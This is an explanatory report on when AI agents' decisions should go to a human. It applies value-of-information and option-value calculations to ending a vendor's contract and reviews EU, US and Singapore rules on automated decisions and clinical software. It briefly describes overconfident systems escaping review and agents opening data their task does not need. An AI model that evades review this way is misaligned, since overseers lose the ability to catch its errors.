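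Ambiguous questions make it harder to tell from a model's confidence whether its answer is bad. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 questions in three versions, one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. They tested 16 confidence measures on five models, scoring each measure from 0 (no better than chance at picking out bad answers) to 1 (perfect). Asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.61 on questions with a single answer, 0.42 when the test also included vague questions, and 0.26 on questions with several acceptable answers. All 16 measures scored lower in both of the ambiguous conditions than on single-answer questions alone.

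Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) report in *When Confidence Fails* that models' confidence on 500 medical exam questions was largely insensitive to lost information, although models differed widely and GPT-5's confidence matched its accuracy comparatively well. This is weaker evidence about missing facts, because neither of their two tests withheld a fact about the patient. One added warnings that details might be incomplete but left the details in place, so a model had little reason to change its answer. The other removed the correct option from the list of answers.

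For contested judgements, even perfect consistency would not show that a model's recommendation is right. A model that recommends termination ten times out of ten may consistently favour one side of the argument.

A more direct safeguard is to list the facts that would settle each type of decision and check that the agent has them. Before ending a vendor's contract, the list might include the current contract, any agreed changes to the dates, and confirmation from the employee who deals with the vendor. If any of these is missing, the agent holds the notice, however confident it is. The list covers only facts that someone thought to include, so the company should add to it after each mistake.

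### The value of a phone call

Finding a missing fact takes time, and some facts aren't worth the trouble. The value of information is the expected cost of the best choice now, minus the expected cost when the decider can learn something first and then choose:

$$\text{value} = \min_{a} E[C(a)] - E_x\!\left[\min_{a} E[C(a)\mid x]\right]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $C(a)$ is its cost, and $x$ is what the decider might learn. The formula averages over the possible values of $x$ because the decider doesn't know $x$ before asking.

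In the vendor example, using illustrative figures, there is a 10% chance that someone agreed to later dates, which would make ending the contract a $400,000 mistake. If nobody did, keeping the vendor will cost $100,000 in further delays. The expected cost is $40,000 for terminating and $90,000 for keeping the vendor, so the company should terminate if it has to choose now.

A phone call to the vendor can change that decision. The company should keep the contract if the vendor produces an email confirming the new dates, and terminate it if no such agreement exists. Since the company avoids the mistake either way, the call is worth $40,000, even though nine times out of ten it doesn't change the decision.

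But the vendor has a reason to lie. Suppose vendors with an agreement always mention it, and 20% of those without one claim to have one. The company should then keep any vendor that claims an agreement. It will keep some bad vendors, at an expected cost of $18,000, which reduces the value of the call to $22,000. If more than about 44% of vendors without an agreement would lie, a claim would be too weak as evidence to change the decision, and the call would be worth nothing. The company can recover most of the lost value by asking for the email.

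The 10% was a guess, but the company doesn't need an exact figure. If the chance of an agreement were 1%, a truthful call would still be worth $4,000, and at 30% it would be worth $70,000. Twenty minutes on the telephone costs far less than either amount.

### Pausing orders instead of ending the contract

Some facts aren't available yet. Suppose the vendor blames the delays on an old machine and says replacing it will end them. Nobody can know whether it will until a test run in two weeks.

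Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) analyses irreversible choices made under uncertainty. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains their argument with a forest that a landowner could clear for farming. The income from farming is known, but the value of preserving the forest is uncertain. Clearing the forest cannot be undone, but an owner who preserves it for now can still clear it after learning more. Comparing only clearing it now with preserving it forever therefore leaves out the option of waiting and then choosing.

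Ending the contract is like clearing the forest, and pausing orders is like waiting. Assume the new machine has a 15% chance of working, and that a wrong termination and a bad vendor cost the same as before. A second supplier can provide the parts for two weeks at an extra cost of $15,000.

- Terminating now has an expected cost of $60,000.
- Committing to keep the vendor has an expected cost of $85,000.
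- Pausing orders and deciding after the test run costs $15,000.

Pausing is the best choice because it leaves both alternatives open until the company knows which is right. It saves $45,000 compared with terminating immediately, although it would look like a waste of $15,000 if the company considered only those two weeks.

Economists measure this benefit in two ways. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value, which grew out of Arrow and Fisher's work, is the value of learning once the decider has chosen to wait. Here that is $60,000, the difference between pausing with and without the test result. Dixit and Pindyck's measure gives the net value of waiting, which is $45,000. The decision to pause should depend on the net figure. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value cannot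 exceed the value of information in the overall decision, although some of these results need modification when the choice is not all-or-nothing. Knowing today whether the machine will work would be worth $60,000, so neither figure exceeds the limit.

According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty. A company also gains nothing if it pauses orders and then terminates without looking at the test result. It pays $75,000 on average, more than if it had terminated at once. Every pause should therefore have an end date and a question that someone will answer by then.

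Waiting can also do permanent damage. The same chapter gives the example of climate policy, where money spent may be impossible to recover, but the harm from further warming may also be irreversible. A small vendor might go bankrupt during a two-week pause. In the vendor example, pausing is better than terminating only if the pause costs less than $60,000, including the vendor's losses.

Comparing acting now with waiting already accounts for irreversibility, so adding a further penalty for it to the stakes would count it twice. There is little evidence on how large option value usually is. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. A company should likewise count the main losses before refining its estimate of option value.

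A company with a second supplier could let the agent pause orders for up to two weeks but reserve termination for the manager, who would decide after seeing the test result.

### Choosing without a probability

If the company can't learn more before it chooses, it needs a rule that doesn't require an exact *p*. The worst-case rule is to pick the option whose highest possible cost is lowest. The minimax regret rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the extra cost of an option over whichever option would have been best. A third approach is to calculate costs across the whole plausible range of *p*, which gives an answer only if the same option has the lowest cost throughout.

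The table applies these rules to earlier examples, with the same stakes, review costs and human error rates.

| Decision | Range for *p* | Agent acts alone | Person decides | Worst case | Minimax regret | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a vendor's contract | 0.5% to 20% | $2,000 to $80,000 | $9,000 | Reserve | Reserve | Unsettled |
| Grant folder access, before an audit | 1% to 8% | $5 to $40 | $25 | Reserve | Automate | Unsettled |
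| Grant folder access, after an audit | 1% to 4% | $5 to $20 | $25 | Automate | Automate | Automate |
| Choose a newsletter's subject line | 0% to 100% | $0 to $50 | $32.50 | Reserve | Automate | Unsettled |

Before the audit, the worst-case rule reserves folder access for humans because automating it could cost $40, compared with $25 for review. Minimax regret favors automating it, because the maximum regret is smaller. If the agent's error rate *p* is 1%, an unnecessary review wastes $20, while if it is 8%, skipping the review costs an extra $15. In a choice between these two options, the worst-case rule amounts to assuming that *p* is at the top of its range, and minimax regret to assuming that it is in the middle.

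The main objection to these rules is that they reserve too many decisions for humans. With no evidence about the agent, the range of possible error rates goes up to 100%, so the worst-case rule reserves every decision where a mistake would cost more than asking a person, including the newsletter. Minimax regret is less extreme, but it still depends on who chooses the range, and a department that doesn't want to give up a decision can always imagine a higher error rate.

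The objection is right for frequent, low-stakes decisions, where the better response is to audit the agent and narrow the range of possible error rates. Caution is easier to defend for terminations. If the agent's true error rate is 0.5%, reserving the decision for a human wastes $7,000 per case, but if it is 20%, automating the decision costs an extra $71,000. Reserving the decision also leaves the company free to automate later if better evidence appears.

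The worst-case rule doesn't always mean leaving the decision to a person. In the suspended-account example, acting could lose at most $2,000 while waiting could lose as much as $20,000, so under this rule the agent should act.

These calculations also treat the manager's 2% error rate as known, although the manager has decided no more terminations than the agent has. If the manager's error rate could also be 20%, the worst case for reserving the decision would be $81,000, and under the rule the decision would go to the agent. Reserving the decision for a person therefore requires a specific reason to expect that person to decide better, such as the manager's knowledge of the telephone call.

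### Several agents sharing one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a purchasing manager who supervises many agents. Each agent has a task with one missing requirement, such as the longest delivery time the manager will accept. The requirement may be in earlier records, or only the manager may know it. In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait. It can also submit a question and withdraw it if a search succeeds. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the total cost of searches, questions, answers and delays.

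Each failed search makes it more likely that the requirement isn't in the records at all. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{r\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - r + r\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

where $r$ is the initial chance that the records contain the requirement, and $\alpha$ is the chance that one search finds it if they do. With $r$ at 60% and $\alpha$ at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After two failures the chance is about 14%, and after five it is about 2%.

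Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work to do needs only two thresholds. The first is the number of failed searches after which it should ask the manager, and the second is the number after which it should stop searching while its question waits. Either can be higher, because the cost of interrupting the manager affects only the first. In their example, searching costs 0.1, an answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, and the manager is available half the time. An agent with a pending question should then stop searching after five failures. If interrupting the manager costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. If it costs 8, the agent should ask after three failures, and if it costs 60, after six.

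It can be better for an agent with other work to ask its question sooner. An agent that still has to calculate shipping costs can do so while the manager considers the question, whereas a search would take time away from the calculation. In one of the paper's examples, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of work. Allowing agents to withdraw questions can also lead them to ask more often while lowering the total cost. A company therefore shouldn't judge its agents only by how rarely they ask.

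Wang and colleagues show that no priority score based only on an agent's own task always gives the best order for a manager to answer agents' questions. In their example, task A is urgent and has a 75% chance of being answerable from the records. Task B is less urgent and has a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which is the least urgent but which only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the manager free for C.

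In 3,942 randomly generated groups of three tasks, adding the third changed which of the other two should come first in only 2.0% of cases and changed the best decision in only 0.8%. A simple priority score may therefore be good enough for many companies.

Wang and colleagues propose a more exact method, which calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the manager. In tests on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 1.87% above in the worst case. It cost 18% less than always asking and 29% less than searching once before asking. It saved only 1.1% compared with a policy that planned each task well but did not account for competition for the manager's time, though this saving grew to 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks. The method also needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the manager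 is available. When the researchers deliberately used wrong estimates, the average cost was within 1% of the optimum, but in one case it was 10% higher.

They also ran a procurement case study in which language-model agents had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that met an unstated delivery limit. The agents read documents that included drafts, superseded requirements and suppliers' own recommendations, and all 640 of their choices were correct. When searching was expensive, the new method cost the same as always asking if the manager was always available, and saved 11.2% on average if the manager was available only a quarter of the time. Savings in the second setting varied widely across the ten groups of tasks, but their average was close to the 9.4% the model predicted.

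The "manager" in the case study was a script that always gave the right answer. The theory likewise assumes that people always answer correctly, and that every successful search returns correct information. In the cost rule, *h* is therefore zero. The results concern when to ask for a fact or a preference, and don't show that a busy manager would judge a contested termination well.

The agents in the model also know from the start which requirement is missing. The purchasing agent does not know about the telephone call, so it would never search for it or ask about it.

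## What laws and official guidance reserve for humans

The cost rule applies only where the law leaves the choice to the company. Some laws require a person to make or review a decision no matter how cheap and accurate the system is, and official guidance adds nonbinding expectations. Most of these rules depend on how a decision affects a person, and very few depend on how uncertain the system is.

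### Legal or similarly significant effects

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dismissing an employee has a legal effect because it ends a contract. The regulation's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

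A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person bring in a human, give their side and contest the decision. Without an exception, a human has to take part before the decision is final. Under these exceptions, the decision is no longer reserved for humans, because a human might review it only afterwards, and only if the affected person asks.

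In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in broad terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low.

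The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. If scoring counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender generally could not. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected never invokes it.

The SCHUFA ruling limits how far a company can rely on the argument that its software only prepares decisions and a human makes them. Suppose an agent scores employees on how likely they are to be stealing data, and a security manager permanently removes the access of almost everyone who scores above 90. A court might treat the score as the decision, even though the manager removes the access. That would extend the ruling, which concerned two separate companies and a gap in legal protection between them. The Court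 also set no figure for how heavily someone must rely on a score before it counts as the decision.

Article 22 probably allows emergency suspensions, because locking an employee's account for an hour is unlikely to affect them as much as losing a loan would. Permanently removing their access and ending their job almost certainly would affect them that much. The regulation's introductory text also allows national law to authorise automated decisions to monitor fraud or keep a service secure.

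### The EU's list of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by intended use. Its high-risk list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, select job applicants, or make decisions on promotion and on ending "work-related contractual relationships". It also includes systems that monitor and evaluate the behaviour of people in those relationships, which might cover an agent that watches employees' logins for signs of theft. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*, the work-related systems are included because they can appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights.

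Article 14 requires human oversight of systems on the list. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to build each system so that overseers can understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which a company uses it.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a company can often comply with what Baum and Laux call a switch instead of a gate. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two-person rule does not cover face-scan logins, which only confirm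 that an employee is who she claims to be.

Adding a human approver does not necessarily take a system off the high-risk list. In one example from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), recruiters can override a tool that ranks candidates, but the tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement matters to the classification only as evidence that the system does narrow procedural work, prepares a task, or improves something a person has already done. An agent that collects delivery records might qualify as preparatory, but one that ranks freelancers for dismissal probably would not.

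These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore use an older dismissal tool well after 2027 without Article 14 applying, but Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

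### Closing a platform worker's account

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, reserves a decision for humans more clearly than either of those laws. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers, drivers, cleaners and translators. National Law Review explains that Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account. The platform must usually explain the decision in writing by the day it takes effect, and answer a challenge within two weeks.

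According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, the directive also requires the people who supervise the platform's automated systems to have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the right to override automated decisions.

Article 10 and the cost rule treat urgent cases differently. Suppose a thief takes over a courier's account and starts redirecting her pay. The cost rule would probably favour suspending the account at once and having a person review it afterwards, as in the earlier example of a suspected attack. Article 10 requires a human to decide whether to suspend the account. A platform can reduce the delay by keeping someone on call, or by having the system hold one payment while that person looks at the case, as long as the hold does not count as restricting the account.

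Only four EU countries (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met the 2 December 2026 deadline to put the directive into national law, according to an EUobserver survey reported in 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. As of late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

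The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and private companies generally don't have to follow it until national law requires them to. In December 2026, a courier in Italy therefore had a protection that a courier in Germany doing the same work for the same app might lack. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and the court can fine them. According to Human Rights Watch, Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for adopting an earlier directive on whistleblowers late.

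### Significant decisions in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so the rules vary by state and by who uses the system.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make a "significant decision" about a state resident. These are decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, health care, or work, including work as an independent contractor. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses must tell people about the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. These duties begin on 1 January 2027. A separate California law from September 2026 concerns firing people by AI alone.

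Colorado's 2024 AI act uses a similar test. A decision is "consequential" if it has a material legal or similarly significant effect on someone's access to such things as jobs, loans, insurance or housing. As passed, the act lets people appeal against an unfavourable decision, with human review if technically feasible, unless the appeal would not be in their interest, for example because delay could endanger their life or safety. Lawmakers postponed the act in 2025, so a company should check which version now applies.

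In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers the federal government's own AI systems. A system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees those decisions. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum does not bind private companies, but a company could use the same definition to decide which of its own systems need closer control.

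### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's IMDA framework addresses agents directly, but it is voluntary. It recommends human approval at certain checkpoints, including high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as sending a message or making a payment, and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database that its task does not require. Unusual behaviour can be a sign that the agent has misunderstood its task.

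The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has worked with banks and technology firms on a proposed framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). They published it on 3 July 2026 as an industry white paper rather than a regulation, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026).

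SAFR addresses the problem that agents act faster than people can intervene. According to the law firm Charltons Quantum, its checkpoints verify and record each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The checks keep the agent within limits that the institution has set in advance. Fintech News Singapore reports that institutions can use the framework with agents that make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications, authorising some actions and sending others to a person.

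Under an arrangement like this, the bank reserves the policy for humans, along with any individual decisions the checkpoints send to them. This suits payments, where amounts and recipients are on record. It would work less well for ending a vendor's contract, because that decision may depend on an unrecorded telephone call, which a checkpoint cannot verify.

Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank should be able to name the risk each human checkpoint controls. Pan lists customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty as the relevant factors, which are close to this report's criteria of stakes and uncertainty. The list is Pan's own, but Pan considers it consistent with Monetary Authority of Singapore guidelines that ask for controls in proportion to risk.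 Pan also cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, while running the model made up 20% to 25%. The figures come from a single use, and Pan's company sells software to businesses that build such agents, but they show that human review can cost much more than running the AI.

### Why the rules look at effects

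The table compares what brings each rule into play with the points at which the system's knowledge matters.

| Rule | What triggers it | Whom it protects | Where the system's knowledge matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effects | Individuals | The company must reduce the risk of errors |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A use on the high-risk list | Mainly individuals | Overseers must be able to understand limits and detect anomalies |
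| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract | Individuals who work through platforms | Not part of the trigger |
| California's rules | A significant decision | State residents | The reviewer must consider other relevant information |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Significant effects on rights or safety | Mainly the public | Agencies must test and monitor the system |
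| IMDA's framework | High stakes, irreversible actions or unusual behaviour | Anyone the agent affects | Unusual behaviour is itself a reason to ask |

Only IMDA's voluntary framework comes close to making uncertainty a reason to involve a person. Under the other five rules, uncertainty matters to how a company builds a system or reviews its decisions, but not to whether the rule applies. A bank that is 99.9% sure an applicant will default still makes a decision with significant effects, so Article 22 still applies. None of the five rules covers an agent that guesses which newsletter subject line will work better.

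Lawmakers have good reasons to base these rules on a decision's effects rather than on the system's uncertainty. A company can know before it buys a system whether the system will affect people's jobs or loans, and a regulator can check this from outside. Uncertainty varies from case to case, and the company holds most of the evidence about it. If the law required human review only when a system reported low confidence, overconfident systems would avoid review. The purchasing agent that reported 97% confidence about the vendor would never have to consult a human. Employees would also lose their right to a hearing whenever the system was almost certainly right.

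But a test based on effects only selects which types of decision need human review. It doesn't identify which of a hundred dismissals lacks a decisive fact, and a reviewer may spend the same ten minutes on each. A company can comply with every rule in the table and still need its own list of facts to check before acting.

### What protects a vendor that is a company

Most of these protections cover only individuals. Article 22 protects a "data subject", meaning a living person. The AI Act's entries on work and credit also concern people, and the Platform Work Directive protects people who do platform work themselves.

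Suppose a publisher's AI agent ends the publisher's arrangements with a self-employed translator, who finds her work through an app, and with a translation agency that has 30 employees. Article 22 may apply to the self-employed translator, and in a country that has adopted the directive, a human must decide whether to close her account. None of these rules requires a human to make the decision about the agency, although several of its employees could lose their jobs as a result.

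EU Regulation 2019/1150 protects businesses that sell to consumers through online platforms such as marketplaces and app stores. A platform that restricts or suspends a seller must give its reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. A platform that stops serving a seller altogether must give its reasons at least 30 days in advance, with exceptions for cases such as repeated breaches. All platforms except small ones must also have a free internal system for handling complaints.

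The regulation doesn't require a human to make the decision, and an agent could write the reasons. Notice and reasons can still bring out missing information. A seller that learns it is losing its account over late deliveries has 30 days to produce the email that changed the dates. In the vendor example, a truthful answer to that question was worth $40,000 to the company, so notice can benefit both sides.

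None of this applies to the manufacturer's vendor, because it sells parts directly to another business, so it has to rely on its contract and general commercial law. The manufacturer therefore has little legal reason to count the vendor's share of the loss, and that share was what made a human decision worthwhile.

Even the sellers' protection may not last, because the European Commission proposed repealing Regulation 2019/1150 in November 2025 as part of a wider revision of digital law. The AI omnibus of 2026 did not repeal it, since the omnibus amends only the regulations on AI, civil aviation and machinery. Sellers should check whether the separate proposal has become law before relying on the 30 days.

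### When a reviewer counts

The word "solely" in Article 22 suggests that a company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". Read literally, this wording would let a company avoid the rule with one click by an employee who looked at nothing.

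According to the law firm DLA Piper, a company's policy may put a person "in the loop" while the actual process gives that person little time, information or authority. Staff then treat the system's recommendation as the default, and the review exists in name only, though the company can still present it as evidence of human oversight.

European privacy regulators rejected this reading in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22. A company cannot avoid the rule by adding a token human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The United Kingdom has since replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* records. Under the new British provisions, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so the guidance's requirement of meaningful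 involvement is now law.

California's rules define human involvement more precisely. The reviewer must

- know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision
- analyse that output, together with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second requirement matters most when information is missing. A reviewer may still not learn about an unrecorded telephone call, but the requirement makes it hard to argue that reading the agent's summary and clicking "approve" is enough.

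The AI Act requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough, since the design of a system and the conditions in which people use it can also cause the bias. They criticise the act for concentrating on the developer, who may have no control over those conditions. For instance, a developer can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether the reviewer gets 96 seconds or ten minutes per case. The requirements described here don't set a minimum time.

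All of these definitions concern the reviewer's position, such as training or authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, adds a test of results. EDPS (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is not just a formality. Oversight is "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. This test is close to the cost rule's condition that the person be more reliable than the agent. But it is guidance, and the EDPS does not supervise private companies.

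A company could start applying a test of results by counting overrides, as IMDA suggests. This works best for frequent decisions. In the folder example, suppose an attentive administrator would overrule 1% of the agent's decisions. The chance that she would overrule none of 300 is about 5%, so a record of 300 decisions with no overrides would suggest that the administrator is approving them without checking.

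The company can learn almost nothing about vendor contracts from the same count. A careful manager who would overrule 3% of proposed terminations has an 83% chance of overruling none of the six that come up in a year. For decisions this rare, the company has to look at how the manager reached each one, including which records she opened and whether she called the vendor.

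## Medical and legal content: when a qualified person must review it

A person approving medical or legal content may need a professional qualification, in addition to the authority and facts that most business decisions require. A marketing manager, for example, can't tell whether 40 milligrams of a drug is safe for a patient with kidney disease. Whether a doctor, pharmacist or lawyer must review a text depends largely on whether it gives general information or advice.

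### From information to advice

A text is closer to advice if it addresses one person's situation, recommends an action, is hard for the reader to check, or is something the law lets only a licensed professional provide. The table compares two texts from each field on these four features.

| Text | Applies to one person's facts? | Recommends an action? | Can the reader check it? | Does the writer need a licence? |
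|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet on cholesterol drugs | No | Only general steps, such as asking a doctor | Partly, against the official label | Usually not |
| Dose for a named patient | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes, for a prescription drug |
| Explanation of notice periods | No | No | Partly, against the contract | No |
| Advice to end a given contract | Yes | Yes | Rarely, without a lawyer | Often, in the United States |

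The right dose may depend on how well the patient's kidneys work and what other medicines she takes. If her last blood test never reached the clinic's records, the system is missing information, and she has no way of noticing. A doctor who reviews the dose can look for the test. Advice to end a contract similarly depends on the contract's exact wording and on anything the two sides agreed later.

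Licensing rules vary by place. US states prohibit the unauthorized practice of law, which roughly means applying the law to someone else's situation without a licence, though each state draws the line differently. In England and Wales, anyone may advise on a contract, and only certain tasks, such as conducting litigation, require authorisation. A purchasing manager who ends her own company's contract needs no licence in either place, but a firm that sells automated advice on ending contracts may need a lawyer in a US state and not in England and Wales.

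A chatbot can move from general information to personal advice within a single conversation. It may begin by explaining what cholesterol drugs do, and then the user types in her weight, her other medicines and the question "How much should I take?" The publisher therefore can't classify the chatbot once, as it can a leaflet, and has to decide what the chatbot does when a user supplies personal facts.

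General information can still do great harm. In the earlier example, a mistake in a leaflet on drug doses would cost $20 million because it would reach every reader. But a pharmacist can protect all of them by reviewing the leaflet once, whereas each dose recommended to an individual needs its own review. The distinction between information and advice therefore affects both whether a qualified person must review the content and how often.

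### When a clinician can check the software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless the software falls under an exclusion. In 2016, Congress excluded software that advises clinicians if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in non-binding guidance:

- The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
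- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a single test result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a clinician's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which data the software uses and how they built and tested it. The output should also point out missing or corrupted patient data. In one of the FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the guidelines and whether any expected information was missing from the record. The clinician can then look for the missing information, though the software flags only gaps in the information its developer expected.

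In another example, the software fails the condition even though the clinician has enough time and training. The software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases. But the clinician can't see what it took from the patient's record, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which variables led to the suggestion. She therefore has little basis for agreeing or disagreeing with the software.

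The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions meets the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendations and are more prone to automation bias under pressure. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may therefore not be regulated as a device, while similar software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours still is.

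The FDA oversees software that fails the test, but failing doesn't reserve the decision for a human. For many devices, the developer must satisfy the agency before selling the software. In effect, the law relies on the clinician's review unless that review is unrealistic, in which case it relies on the regulator's. That makes sense for a sepsis alarm, since the patient could die while a clinician studied the algorithm.

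Software that gives recommendations directly to patients or their carers counts as a medical device, because no clinician reviews the recommendation before someone follows it. The FDA gives the example of software that calculates an insulin dose from a diabetic's meal, blood sugar and planned exercise. But the agency does not enforce the device rules for some lower-risk products.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the 2026 guidance as more permissive than the 2022 version, which critics attacked. The FDA now does not enforce its device rules against software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency made the changes without seeking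 public comment, and that its commissioner said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Clinicians may find it easier to accept a single recommendation without thinking than to choose from a list, so the change makes their own review more important.

### Decisions that need a licensed professional

Some state laws reserve the decision itself for a qualified person. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care for lack of medical necessity. Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* explains that an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on its own. The law took effect in January 2025.

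The restriction covers only refusals, so other staff at the health plan may still approve requests. This fits the cost rule, because a wrongful approval costs the insurer money, while a wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment. A manufacturer could similarly let its agent extend a vendor's contract for a month but not end it.

Supporters of the law, quoted by the California State Senate, argued that an algorithm lacks full information about a patient's medical history and needs. This argument justifies human review only if the physician reads the patient's file.

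The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public. According to Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), therapists may use AI if they keep full responsibility for it, but AI may not make decisions about patients. A system may draft a treatment plan for the therapist to review and approve, but it may not hold a therapeutic conversation with a client. A therapist can take a day to review a plan but would have to approve every reply in a conversation within seconds.

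Drug companies also review promotional material before releasing it, usually through a committee of medical, legal and regulatory staff. In the United States, this review is mostly company practice. The company generally sends the FDA a copy when it first uses the material, and the agency does not approve it in advance. In Britain, the industry's code of practice generally requires a doctor or pharmacist to certify it before release. An agent that drafts a hundred versions of an advertisement in an hour would overwhelm either process. The committee could instead approve a set of claims for the agent to combine, but someone would still have to check the combinations, because two accurate claims about a drug's benefits can mislead if the agent leaves out the risks.

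### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A licensed reviewer may still have almost no chance to review anything. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) draws on internal documents and interviews with former executives to describe PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the American health insurer Cigna. The software compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it, and sent mismatches to a company doctor to reject in batches.

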